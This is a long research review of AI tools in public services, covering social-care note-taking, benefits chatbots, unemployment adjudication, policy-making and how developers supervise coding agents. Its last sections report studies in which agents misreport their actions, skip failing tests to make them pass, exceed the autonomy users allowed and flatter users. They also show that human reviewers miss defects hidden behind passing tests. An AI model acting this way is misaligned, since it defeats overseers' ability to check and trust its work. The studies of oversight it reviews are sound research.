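Templates influence a case record before the draft exists. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described in the CELCIS webinar how his staff use a tool called Magic Notes. Staff must edit every note and copy it into the council's system themselves, because the tool can't write to it. But the tool fits each conversation to a template. The template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. The council helped shape its case-note template by giving the tool's maker, Beam, 10 or 20 examples of good notes.

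Whoever chooses those examples therefore affects every record the tool drafts, including those that staff check carefully. If the good examples all started with a person's strengths, the draft would probably mention the widower's confidence before his fridge. The social worker could change the order, but she would have to notice that it mattered.

The council also has Beam delete each transcript within 90 days. This protects people's privacy, but once a transcript is deleted, nobody can check the record against what was said. A parent who disputes a note in court a year later would have only her memory to set against the social worker's signed record. Researchers who want to count errors would have to get permission to compare transcripts with records within those 90 days.

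### Magic Notes in three councils

Beam commissioned an earlier evaluation of Magic Notes, which covered a trial in Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024. Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for AI research, analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff and interviewed 11 of them. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

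Swindon's figures were the most striking. The average conversation for a Care Act assessment, which establishes what support an adult needs, fell from 90 minutes to 35, and the time spent on follow-up notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The time saved on notes is easy to understand, since the tool writes the first draft. The figures alone don't show why the conversations got shorter. Social workers may have spent much of the 90 minutes typing, in which case little was lost, or they may now ask fewer questions, which could give the person being assessed less chance to explain their situation.

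Interviewees also told Procter and Zhydkov about inaccuracies. One said the tool made assumptions about people's needs or how well they understood things. Another refused to paste in a full summary because the tool was "almost making professional judgements". The second remark matters for who shapes a record, because a judgement about what someone understands can affect the care they get. But it is one person's impression, and that person kept control of the final text.

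In both British studies, social workers liked the tools but had to correct their output. The Turing researchers could see how staff used the tool. The Ada researchers relied on interviews, but they covered far more councils and found how much checking varied. Staff in both studies said they were more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. They can judge whether they looked up more often, but not whether the people they spoke with felt better understood.

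### The Los Angeles chatbot

The chatbot in Los Angeles was for a later stage of casework, when caseworkers had to work out what help a client could get. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) reports that Imagine LA, a non-profit that works on poverty and homelessness, launched it with Nava, a company that builds technology for government agencies. Nava's *Assistive Chatbot* explains that caseworkers can type in questions while on the phone with a client. The chatbot includes direct quotations from its sources so that caseworkers can check its answers.

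Nava describes two tests. The first, a randomized trial with 125 caseworkers, used questions from hypothetical clients, based on real experiences, to measure how seeing an AI-generated answer affected accuracy. The second was a 14-week pilot in real work with 61 caseworkers at six organisations, and it included a comparison group.

*Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. But in the pilot, use tended to decline over time unless organisations kept encouraging it.

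The two tests measured different things. In the trial, researchers put the chatbot's answer in front of the caseworker. In the pilot, she had to realise that she needed help, stop what she was doing and type a question. The evaluation concluded that organisations need to provide continuing support, but there are at least three other possible reasons for the decline:

- *Hard questions may be rare.* If a caseworker gets 50 questions a week and can already answer 45, the chatbot is useful five times a week, which may be too seldom for using it to become a habit.
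- *Caseworkers may have learned the answers.* Someone who has looked up how students qualify for food stamps may not need to ask again. The decline would then partly be a sign of success.
- *They may not know when they are wrong.* A caseworker who is confident in a mistaken answer has no reason to consult the chatbot. In the trial she would have seen its answer anyway.

The answers may also have been tiring to read. They were easier than the original policy manuals but still required a US 10th- to 12th-grade reading level.

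Researchers could test the second and third explanations by having caseworkers answer the trial's questions without the chatbot after the pilot. If they had learned the answers, they would score higher than before. If their scores hadn't changed and they were still confident in wrong answers, falling use would be a problem that reminders alone might not solve.

The trial gave direct evidence that a model's answer can change what a caseworker says a client is entitled to. In the pilot, the chatbot could have that influence only when someone used it, so its effect on clients' benefits presumably shrank as use fell. A tool's effect in an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of its effect in an office.

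### Unemployment claims in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study with Colorado's labour department, gives the closest view of how officials work with a model's draft. When someone leaves a job and claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator decides whether the reason for leaving makes them eligible, and sends follow-up questions if the worker and employer disagree. The researchers first watched adjudicators at work and found that many kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets and copied from them into each case.

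The researchers built a tool with two parts. One model read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked topics or added instructions, and a second model drafted questions, which she could edit, delete or add to. The trial worked as follows:

1. The researchers drew 200 old claims in which the worker had quit.
2. They gave each claim to four of eight adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without it.
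3. Each adjudicator switched between the two conditions every week. Together they produced 788 drafts.
4. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, although only half thought it saved time. It saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Drafts written with the tool were slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and reviewers didn't rate them significantly better or worse. The tool may still have been useful by making the work less tedious, but a department that had only surveyed its staff would probably have bought it to save time.

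Comparing the model only with past work would also have been misleading, because it would have credited the model with improvements that people also made without it. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the department had sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the department's in 31%. But questions written by adjudicators in the trial who worked without the tool beat the department's by even more, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually experienced, or may have taken more care because they were in a study and had no backlog.

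Magesh and colleagues also found that adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and discarded only 1% entirely. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence of over-reliance on the model. This is reasonable for the trial, but its adjudicators had no backlog, whereas the British social workers who checked records in two minutes had visits to get to. The trial shows that people can supervise a model, but not that they will keep doing it during a recession, when claims pile up.

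The tool seemed to help two adjudicators in particular. They said it often gave them topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated their work without the tool below their colleagues', but strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. The tool could make decisions depend less on which adjudicator a claimant gets, but this evidence comes from only two people.

Adjudicators still decided whether to ask any questions, and they asked questions in 87% of claims both with and without the tool. The model had more influence on which subjects came up, because adjudicators regularly used its suggested topics. Two people worked on each claim with the tool and two without, so researchers could test this influence further by counting how often the model's topics appeared in the unaided drafts. Topics that rarely appeared there would be ones the model had introduced. None of the questions reached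 a real claimant, because the department had already decided every case.

### Child welfare notes in Canada

An official who takes over an old case relies on what others have written. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, studied whether a model could help with this at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. It gave the researchers notes on 720 families whose cases had closed, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

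Each family normally has a plan that lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. For 100 cases, the researchers used Llama 3.1 to check whether each note showed work on one of these activities. They could run this small model without sending the notes to an outside company. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand, asking the agency's staff about unclear ones.

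The model and the researcher agreed less on longer cases than on the shortest ones. Their *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.60 for cases lasting up to 145 days, 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for longer ones. The model tended to label progress where the researcher didn't, and did so slightly more often in longer cases. A manager who used its labels to find families ready to leave would therefore be most likely to make mistakes on the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand.

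Judging from the notes, part of the reason is that new problems had overtaken the plan in the longest cases, so fewer of the later notes were about it. For example, a plan might call for a parent to have good contact with a child, and then a court might place the parent under house arrest. A caseworker would know that the plan was out of date, but a count of notes that mention it could make the family look as though it had stopped trying.

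This study examined the written record directly, but no caseworker used the model on a live case. Its findings also depend on what the caseworkers chose to write, including any exaggerations.

In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with 51 social service staff in a Southeast Asian country, 24 of whom tried a prototype on anonymised files from their own recent clients. It used GPT-4 to write reports, assess risks and propose plans for helping the client. Several said they could copy and paste its reports. One newer worker, unsure what to do for a client, said the sample plans helped her understand the options, while some senior staff feared that juniors would stop thinking critically. The researchers watched staff use the tool only in group sessions of under an hour, so they couldn't see whether anyone would follow its plans with a real family.

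### The people in the records

The British interviews, the Colorado trial and the Canadian study drew on officials or their files, and the Los Angeles trial used invented clients. The person a record describes often knows best whether it is accurate, but the researchers mostly learned about these people second-hand. Bruff's interviewees said few families objected to the recording, and Morgan said the same of Dumfries and Galloway. Morgan added that the refusals had come from parents and carers, and that children may go along with recording because adults have more power. Bruff reported that some children were uneasy about a recording device because of earlier police interviews.

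Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, call the public's views "heavily underexplored". Jed Meers described a survey experiment on these views in the CELCIS webinar. His team recruited carers in England and gave each of them one of three versions of a story about a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, a tool like Magic Notes wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third included the same tool but didn't mention a check.

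Ratings fell sharply on nearly every measure when a check was not mentioned. When one was mentioned, carers rated the tool above handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but below them on privacy and on being treated as a person rather than a case. In written comments, most carers cautiously supported the tool but wanted the chance to consent and an assurance that someone would review the output.

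The carers' support therefore depended on the social worker's check, the step that varied most in the Ada interviews. A carer who reads that a social worker checked the summary may assume they compared it with what was said, when they may have only skimmed it for two minutes. The carers were also judging an invented assessment, so they couldn't say whether a record of their own was right.

A University of Oxford study of AI note-taking in general practice is designed to cover more of this by watching consultations, interviewing patients and clinicians, and comparing doctors' notes with the AI's. A similar study in social care could also show each person the record of their visit while the transcript still exists, and ask what is wrong or missing, such as the fridge in the widower's assessment.

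## How is language-model use studied inside policy-making?

Researchers study language-model use in policy-making almost entirely through surveys and interviews with officials. No published study appears to have followed a policy through a ministry or parliament and watched officials use a model. The evidence shows that officials use chatbots to search, summarise, draft and think of options, and that most believe they remain in charge, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use changes the resulting policies.

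### Why influence is hard to see

Suppose a ministry wants fewer pupils to miss school. An official asks a chatbot for options, and it suggests fines for parents, text-message reminders and more attendance officers. She checks the evidence on each and recommends reminders, and her minister agrees. Many of the absent pupils have no bus, but nobody considered a better bus service because the chatbot didn't suggest it. A reader of her paper couldn't tell that the options came from a chatbot.

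A social worker can check an AI-written note against the conversation it records, but an official has no original against which to check an AI-written list of options. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the British think tank Institute for Government, warns that if an official has a model write the first draft of her advice, the draft may favour some political principles without making this clear. Unless she notices, her advice may include assumptions that her minister would reject. The paper adds that models tend to give standard answers and seldom suggest radical ones unless pushed.

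*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides policy-making into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. A model could shape the first three stages without writing any of the draft, so the finished text is a poor place to look for its influence.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in public government documents. They found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of their ten sources showed statistically significant signs. In the Chinese sources, the signs were concentrated closer to policy work than in the others. This is useful evidence that governments are using models, but because the method relies on wording, it will detect an official who had a model polish her own argument and miss one who took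 her options from a model and wrote them up herself.

Even a distinctive match between a policy and chatbot output may not prove that officials used a chatbot. When the Trump administration announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the numbers, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, recounts the episode and concedes that nobody can prove the link.

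### The Copilot trial at the Department for Work and Pensions

Governments have mostly studied how much time staff save, which is easier to measure. DWP (2026) evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and covered 3,549 staff who had licences between October 2024 and March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Britain's benefits system, but the trial included only central office staff, in areas such as policy, finance and digital services. The evaluation didn't report results for policy staff separately.

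The evaluation had three parts:

- A *survey of users* went to everyone with a licence, and 1,716 replied (48%).
- A *comparison survey* went to 9,300 staff without licences, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied (27%).
- *Interviews* of about an hour with 19 users covered how they learned to use Copilot, what they used it for and how far they trusted it.

An earlier British experiment with 20,000 civil servants reported savings of 26 minutes a day, but it had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated savings of 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences between users and non-users in grade, age, job and interest in AI. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher.

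The 19-minute estimate is less solid than it looks. It was 11 minutes before DWP adjusted for interest in AI. DWP attributes the difference to enthusiasts spending longer on tasks such as searching and editing anyway, which hides part of the time Copilot saves them. That is plausible, but DWP asked people about their earlier interest after they had started using Copilot, and it acknowledges that using the tool may have changed their answers. Nearly half of the 19 minutes therefore depends on how accurately people remembered their earlier interest.

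The headline figure appears to be an average saving per task rather than a total for the day. DWP estimated savings for eight tasks, from 9 minutes on meeting notes to 26 on searching for information. These add up to 155 minutes, an average of about 19 per task.

### What the minutes leave out

The largest time saving was in searching for information, which is also how officials learn what their options are. The official working on school absence might once have read three reports and now reads Copilot's summary of them. She saves 26 minutes whether the summary includes everything she needs or leaves out the page about buses, so the time saved doesn't show whether she missed something.

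DWP's measure of quality doesn't show which happened, because it records how satisfied people were with their own work. Nobody compared the documents that users and non-users produced. In a planning exercise in summer 2024, the department had listed over-reliance on Copilot as a risk, along with poor decisions if people didn't check its output enough. But the eleven statistical tests it planned covered time, job satisfaction and self-rated quality.

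In the interviews, users said they reviewed and edited what Copilot produced because they felt responsible for the final product. They trusted it most on familiar material, where they could tell if it was wrong, and were warier when it drew on the web. But they often relied on their own expertise instead of Copilot for tasks they knew well. If these accounts are accurate, people use Copilot more where they know less. A careful reader who doesn't know a subject can catch an odd sentence but will probably not notice a missing policy option.

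A smaller Canadian trial suggests that coming up with ideas is a popular use. The Government of British Columbia's *The CITZ Research, Statistics and Records Division takes generative AI to work* describes five months with 30 research and records staff, who most often named "ideating and outlining" as their favourite use. They estimated that they saved 4.6 hours a week, but this doesn't measure how many of the ideas in the outlines came from staff and how many from the model.

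### What officials say about judgement, drafting and responsibility

Two interview studies asked about these matters directly. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian government agencies between November 2024 and January 2025 for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) held 31 interviews in eight administrations between March and November 2025 for *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The administrations included a German federal ministry and a Commission department, but also two cities and two social-security agencies.

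The two groups described similar drafting habits. Some Australians used Copilot to write the first draft of a policy brief, and Copilot or ChatGPT to get an early sense of an issue's risks and possible solutions. European officials used models to generate alternatives, test ideas and structure their thinking. A bus service could be left out of a policy on school absence at these stages.

The Australians also said that experienced staff were increasingly using AI to write first drafts that juniors used to write. The Institute for Government sees a paradox, because officials need expertise to correct a model and have traditionally gained it by doing the searching and summarising that models now do.

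Most of the Australians expected AI to add to human ability rather than replace it, but one worried that people would defer to the tool because "maybe it knows something that I don't". A data scientist in the European study admitted depending on AI more than they would like. Other Europeans feared losing touch with how their work is done, although interviewees generally said they checked a model's answers and didn't treat them as authoritative.

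The Australians pointed out that many laws require a particular officer to make a decision, and one asked how such a "mosaic of obligations" could ever pass to a machine. The law establishes who is accountable for the policy on school absence, but not who drew up the options. An official can be fully accountable for choosing among three options even if she never saw a fourth that was left out.

These interview accounts have several weaknesses. Hart and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI in government and spoke to them for 33 minutes on average, and some interviewees admitted that they seldom used the tools. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on AI projects, and their report identifies speakers only by job title, so a reader can't separate the policy advisers from the software staff. More fundamentally, an official can remember asking a chatbot for alternatives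 but can't reliably say which ones she would have thought of without it.

Both studies also found officials using tools their employers hadn't approved. One Australian paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it for work on a personal iPad. A European data scientist suspected that such use was "very significant". Some turned to outside products because the approved tools could do less.

### A minister's chatbot

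Journalists and campaigners have asked for the prompts themselves to avoid relying on self-reports. In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. Some were trivial, such as which podcasts he should appear on, but one was a policy question about why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

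AlgorithmWatch sent similar requests in Germany, asking for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots as minister. But Wildberger had told *Die Zeit* that he often used them, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would dictate his ideas, ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the answer and try again, usually four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, and the chancellery missed its deadline.

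The ministry's reply could be true. He may use a private account that the ministry can't see, or the ministry may count thinking aloud to a chatbot as a personal activity, like talking a problem over with a friend. AlgorithmWatch asked only about official use, so the ministry could give an empty answer by reading "official" narrowly.

The narrow reading has some merit. Governments don't make ministers record their private thoughts, and a minister who expected his half-formed ideas to appear in a newspaper might stop testing them on anyone. AlgorithmWatch replies that a digital minister's thoughts shape what his ministry does, so it is hard to see how such use falls outside his function. Wildberger's request for additional ideas favours AlgorithmWatch's view. A friend who regularly gave a minister policy ideas would also attract questions, and a chat, unlike a spoken conversation, leaves a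 written record.

Freedom-of-information requests can only obtain records that the government accepts it holds. They also don't cover the Australian with the iPad. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said publicly that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to specific wording, but he didn't name the tool.

### Testing the model with an official's questions

AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts, so it wrote its own, based partly on government guidance that officials should give a chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. It sent many variations of these prompts to several models through their APIs.

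In one test, a policy analyst asked a model for replies to two politicians' offices about AI regulation, including which position the evidence better supported. The model favoured strong regulation in its reply to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and caution in its reply to that of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. It expressed medium confidence both times, and both emails had asked it to be evidence-based. The emails stated opposite worries, one about dominant companies and the other about compliance costs, so the model may have been responding to those and not to the names, although AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference to switching the politician. The shift looks like the sycophancy that simulated users drew from ChatGPT.

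A second test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university research institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the second attribution as implausible and lowered its rating. Many people would instead rate the argument higher, since one that persuades opponents of nuclear power may be unusually good.

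AlgorithmWatch ran these tests to find out what can happen, not how often it happens, and some similar changes had no effect. The tests also don't show that any official has received such an answer. They are still a reason to seek officials' real prompts, because an official who checked every fact in the Esken briefing might find nothing wrong with it.

### A study that could detect influence

Hart and colleagues recommend placing researchers inside teams as they adopt AI and following different kinds of policy work over time. Such a study could trace where each option came from:

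1. *Record the starting point.* Before anyone opens a chatbot, the official working on school absence writes down what she thinks the problem is and lists the options she can see.
2. *Keep the prompts.* The approved tool saves every question and answer with the date and the model's name.
3. *Keep every draft.* The team stores each version of the advice, including what people cut.
4. *Trace the options.* For each option in any draft, a researcher finds where it first appeared, whether on her list, in a chatbot's answer, in a meeting or in a note from the minister's office.
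5. *Compare with people working without a model.* Another official works on the same question unaided, as some of the Colorado adjudicators did with the same claims.

Suppose the final advice contains six options. Three were on her first list, two came from the chatbot and one came from a colleague. She might have thought of the chatbot's two within a week anyway, which is why the fifth step is necessary. If unaided officials regularly reach the same six options, the chatbot mainly saved time.

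The study could also show whether officials who use the same model start to think alike. AlgorithmWatch points out that nobody can see this risk by reviewing one document at a time. To compare two officials' lists, the researcher would divide the number of options they share by the number of distinct options across both. Two lists of five with three options in common would score 3/7, or 43%, while two with one in common would score 1/9, or 11%. If pairs of officials with chatbots consistently scored higher than pairs without, the model would be narrowing the range of options considered, even if each list looked sensible.

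Some existing proposals would supply part of the record. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributed to, and fuller disclosure when the model helps with substance rather than just wording. But a disclosure statement gives much less detail than a log. In their own statement, they write that a model helped to collect and synthesise their sources, critiqued parts of the paper and drafted its summary table, and that the argument is their own. Readers cannot tell whether the model first suggested any of the five principles.

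The first obstacle is that asking officials to list their own options before they consult a chatbot would probably reduce the influence being measured, because making such a list is a good way to resist it. Researchers could ask only half the participants to write a list and see whether the two groups' final advice differs.

Private use is harder to deal with. If officials know that researchers, or later the public, can read their prompts, some will ask awkward questions on their personal phones instead, and the logs will make the process look tidier than it was. A promise not to publish the prompts would help, but freedom-of-information law might prevent a ministry from keeping it.

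Ministries also have reasons to refuse. Advice to ministers is often confidential, and a log of rejected options would help the opposition. Few policies are alike, so even a willing ministry might provide only a handful of comparisons a year, and in some of them the minister will have chosen before the official writes anything. The tools may also be short-lived. Redbox, the British government's chatbot, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down.

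A ministry could start with policy questions it has already settled, much as Colorado's labour department did with closed claims. Officials who hadn't worked on the original policy would each spend a day on one of these questions, half of them with a chatbot. Researchers would then compare the options the officials listed with each other and with those the ministry considered at the time. Little of the material would still be confidential, and researchers could repeat the exercise with dozens of people. The exercise would leave out ministers, real deadlines and officials' private phones, so it could show whether a chatbot changes which options officials list, but not how often this changes a policy.

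## What do people do when they supervise agents at work?

People who supervise agents do most of their supervising before the agent starts and after it finishes, and seldom watch it run. They set limits, agree on a plan and then check the result, often by running tests or skimming a summary. In a laboratory study, people who worked this way missed most of the errors that the tests didn't expose, and they usually felt sure of the result. Most evidence about real jobs comes from interviews and surveys, many of them with programmers who use agents heavily.

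### Watching work that happens out of sight

A fieldworker in a child welfare office could watch a caseworker fill in an assessment and ask why she had raised a score. A fieldworker sitting beside a developer who uses an agent may see him type one request and then answer email for ten minutes while the agent opens files, tries one method, drops it for another and writes several hundred lines of code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, its changing plans and its exchanges with other programs. Agents produce all this faster than anyone can read it.

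Researchers need several accounts of the same session because each is limited on its own. In an interview, a developer can explain his reasons and what he believes he checked. A screen recording shows which files he opened and for how long, but not whether he read them. The agent's session record lists its actions, but its written reasoning may not match what drove them.

Only one of the studies below combined interviews with recordings, and it took place in a laboratory. The others rely on what people told researchers, so they are better evidence of people's habits and reasons than of whether their supervision worked.

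### How developers say they supervise

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. They found four kinds of oversight work:

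- *Control in advance.* Developers set rules before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. One called the file of standing instructions "the most important asset", while another had hardly touched the default settings.
- *Planning together.* The developer and the agent agree a plan, and the developer splits the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One sometimes wrote the crucial lines himself or herself to show the agent what to do.
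- *Monitoring during the run.* Few did this. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble.
- *Review afterwards.* Developers read the changed code, ran tests and sent work back. They talked about this more than anything else.

Developers control much of the result through planning, because the agent has to decide whatever the plan leaves out. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, lost track of it hours later and made a different one elsewhere. The agent has few choices left when a developer specifies what each small function receives and returns, but thousands when she asks for a whole application, and she will learn about those in review or not at all.

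The developers found it hard to review an agent's work. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. After each correction they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed something else. How carefully they read depended on the job. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation of it in meetings. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

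To save time, the developers used four rules of thumb. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and diagrams for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

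Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. That is fair, because people who supervise human colleagues rely on plans and summaries too. But another developer in the study said that agents sometimes ignore instructions and go off on a tangent, so a plan may not match what the agent did. The researchers didn't inspect the code, so they couldn't measure how often the shortcuts fail.

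The sample is also narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The 17 mostly gave agents small tasks, which the researchers think is why the developers didn't bother to watch. Agents have since taken on longer jobs, and the habits developers had in summer 2025 may not suit longer jobs.

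### Feeling careful and catching the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on people's trust in passing tests. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with an agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks and faulty code that visibly failed the checks for two more. For the other two, its code had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They recorded screens, keystrokes, messages to the agent and eye movements, and interviewed participants at the end.

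They distinguish three things that "oversight" can mean:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, which they rated from 1 to 5.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running tests of their own.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

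Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one. They had usually done some checking, as the table shows.

| Step reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
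| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about differently. In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

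An analyst who counted checks in a log would conclude that people had supervised the agent in 65 of these 71 cases. Rates of approval and interruption, such as those in Claude Code's records, can mislead in the same way.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of that time not typing, and may have been thinking. But some of the extra time probably went to fixing the defect after they found it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate the two outcomes.

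Beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who seldom did. An agent can therefore let beginners hand in work they can't judge, and practice with agents may not teach them to judge it.

People seemed to be more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

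The 39% success rate is a poor estimate of how often people would succeed in an office. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, which would make them check less than at work. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, and participants saw their results halfway through. One said this made them suspect a trap. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second.

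### What goes wrong, and what people notice

Besides writing wrong code, an agent can finish a job in a way the user never wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *delegation failure* for cases where an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task. The researchers developed most of their failure categories by reading Reddit posts themselves, and added six more after a language model looked for gaps. They then had a model search 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It found 6,623 reports of delegation failures, which fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

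| Group | What users report | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent runs on without progress, costs too much or stops early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores instructions or departs from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It gives a false account of its actions, tools or sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary | It does more than the user allowed, or asks too little or too often | 15.7% |
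| Social norms | It flatters, gives way or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals data to people who shouldn't have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It meets the target and misses the purpose | 1.9% |

Several of the reported problems are relevant to the developers' shortcuts. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent departed from an agreed or expected course, and in 10.3% it claimed to have done things it hadn't. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped instead.

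The shares don't measure how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys them and most of the larger forums were about programming. The program also missed about a third of the failures in a hand-checked sample. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify kinds of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026.

The researchers first asked 73 people to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the study's 23 categories of failure. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many recognised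 it in the scenarios. An interviewer who asks "what goes wrong?" will therefore hear about a small and unrepresentative selection of failures.

Recognition has limits too, because people may not notice some failures. Participants thought the most serious ones were the hardest to spot, including agents taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting what they had done. Some people who said they hadn't experienced these failures may have missed them.

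People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than people who had not, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned that the damage is usually small and how to repair it. Another possible explanation is that the sample consisted of frequent users, so it left out anyone who had stopped using agents after a bad failure.

Repairs can take a lot of work. One participant, who rated a failure only slightly serious, threw away everything the agent had changed, redid the task by hand and has since checked changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those suggested. For agents that misreported their work, people more often proposed checking the work themselves.

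### When the system's answer becomes the order

Unlike the developers, many workers can't choose whether to use an agent and can't throw its work away. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in American healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each, and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. These were mainly diagnostic aids, loan-approval software and scheduling programs. The paper doesn't describe them as language-model agents, but its findings are useful here because they concern what happens to the person when a system takes over a decision.

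The researchers describe three roles for the system, including assistant and arbiter. An *assistant* gives advice and leaves the decision to the worker. Doctors used their systems this way, and one radiologist called the human "the gold standard". An *arbiter* makes the decision, which the worker then has to explain. A banker whose software had refused a loan still had to face the customer: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two bank staff described applicants whose bankruptcies were connected with natural disasters or medical insurance. They thought the software had missed this, and they had little means of adding the information.

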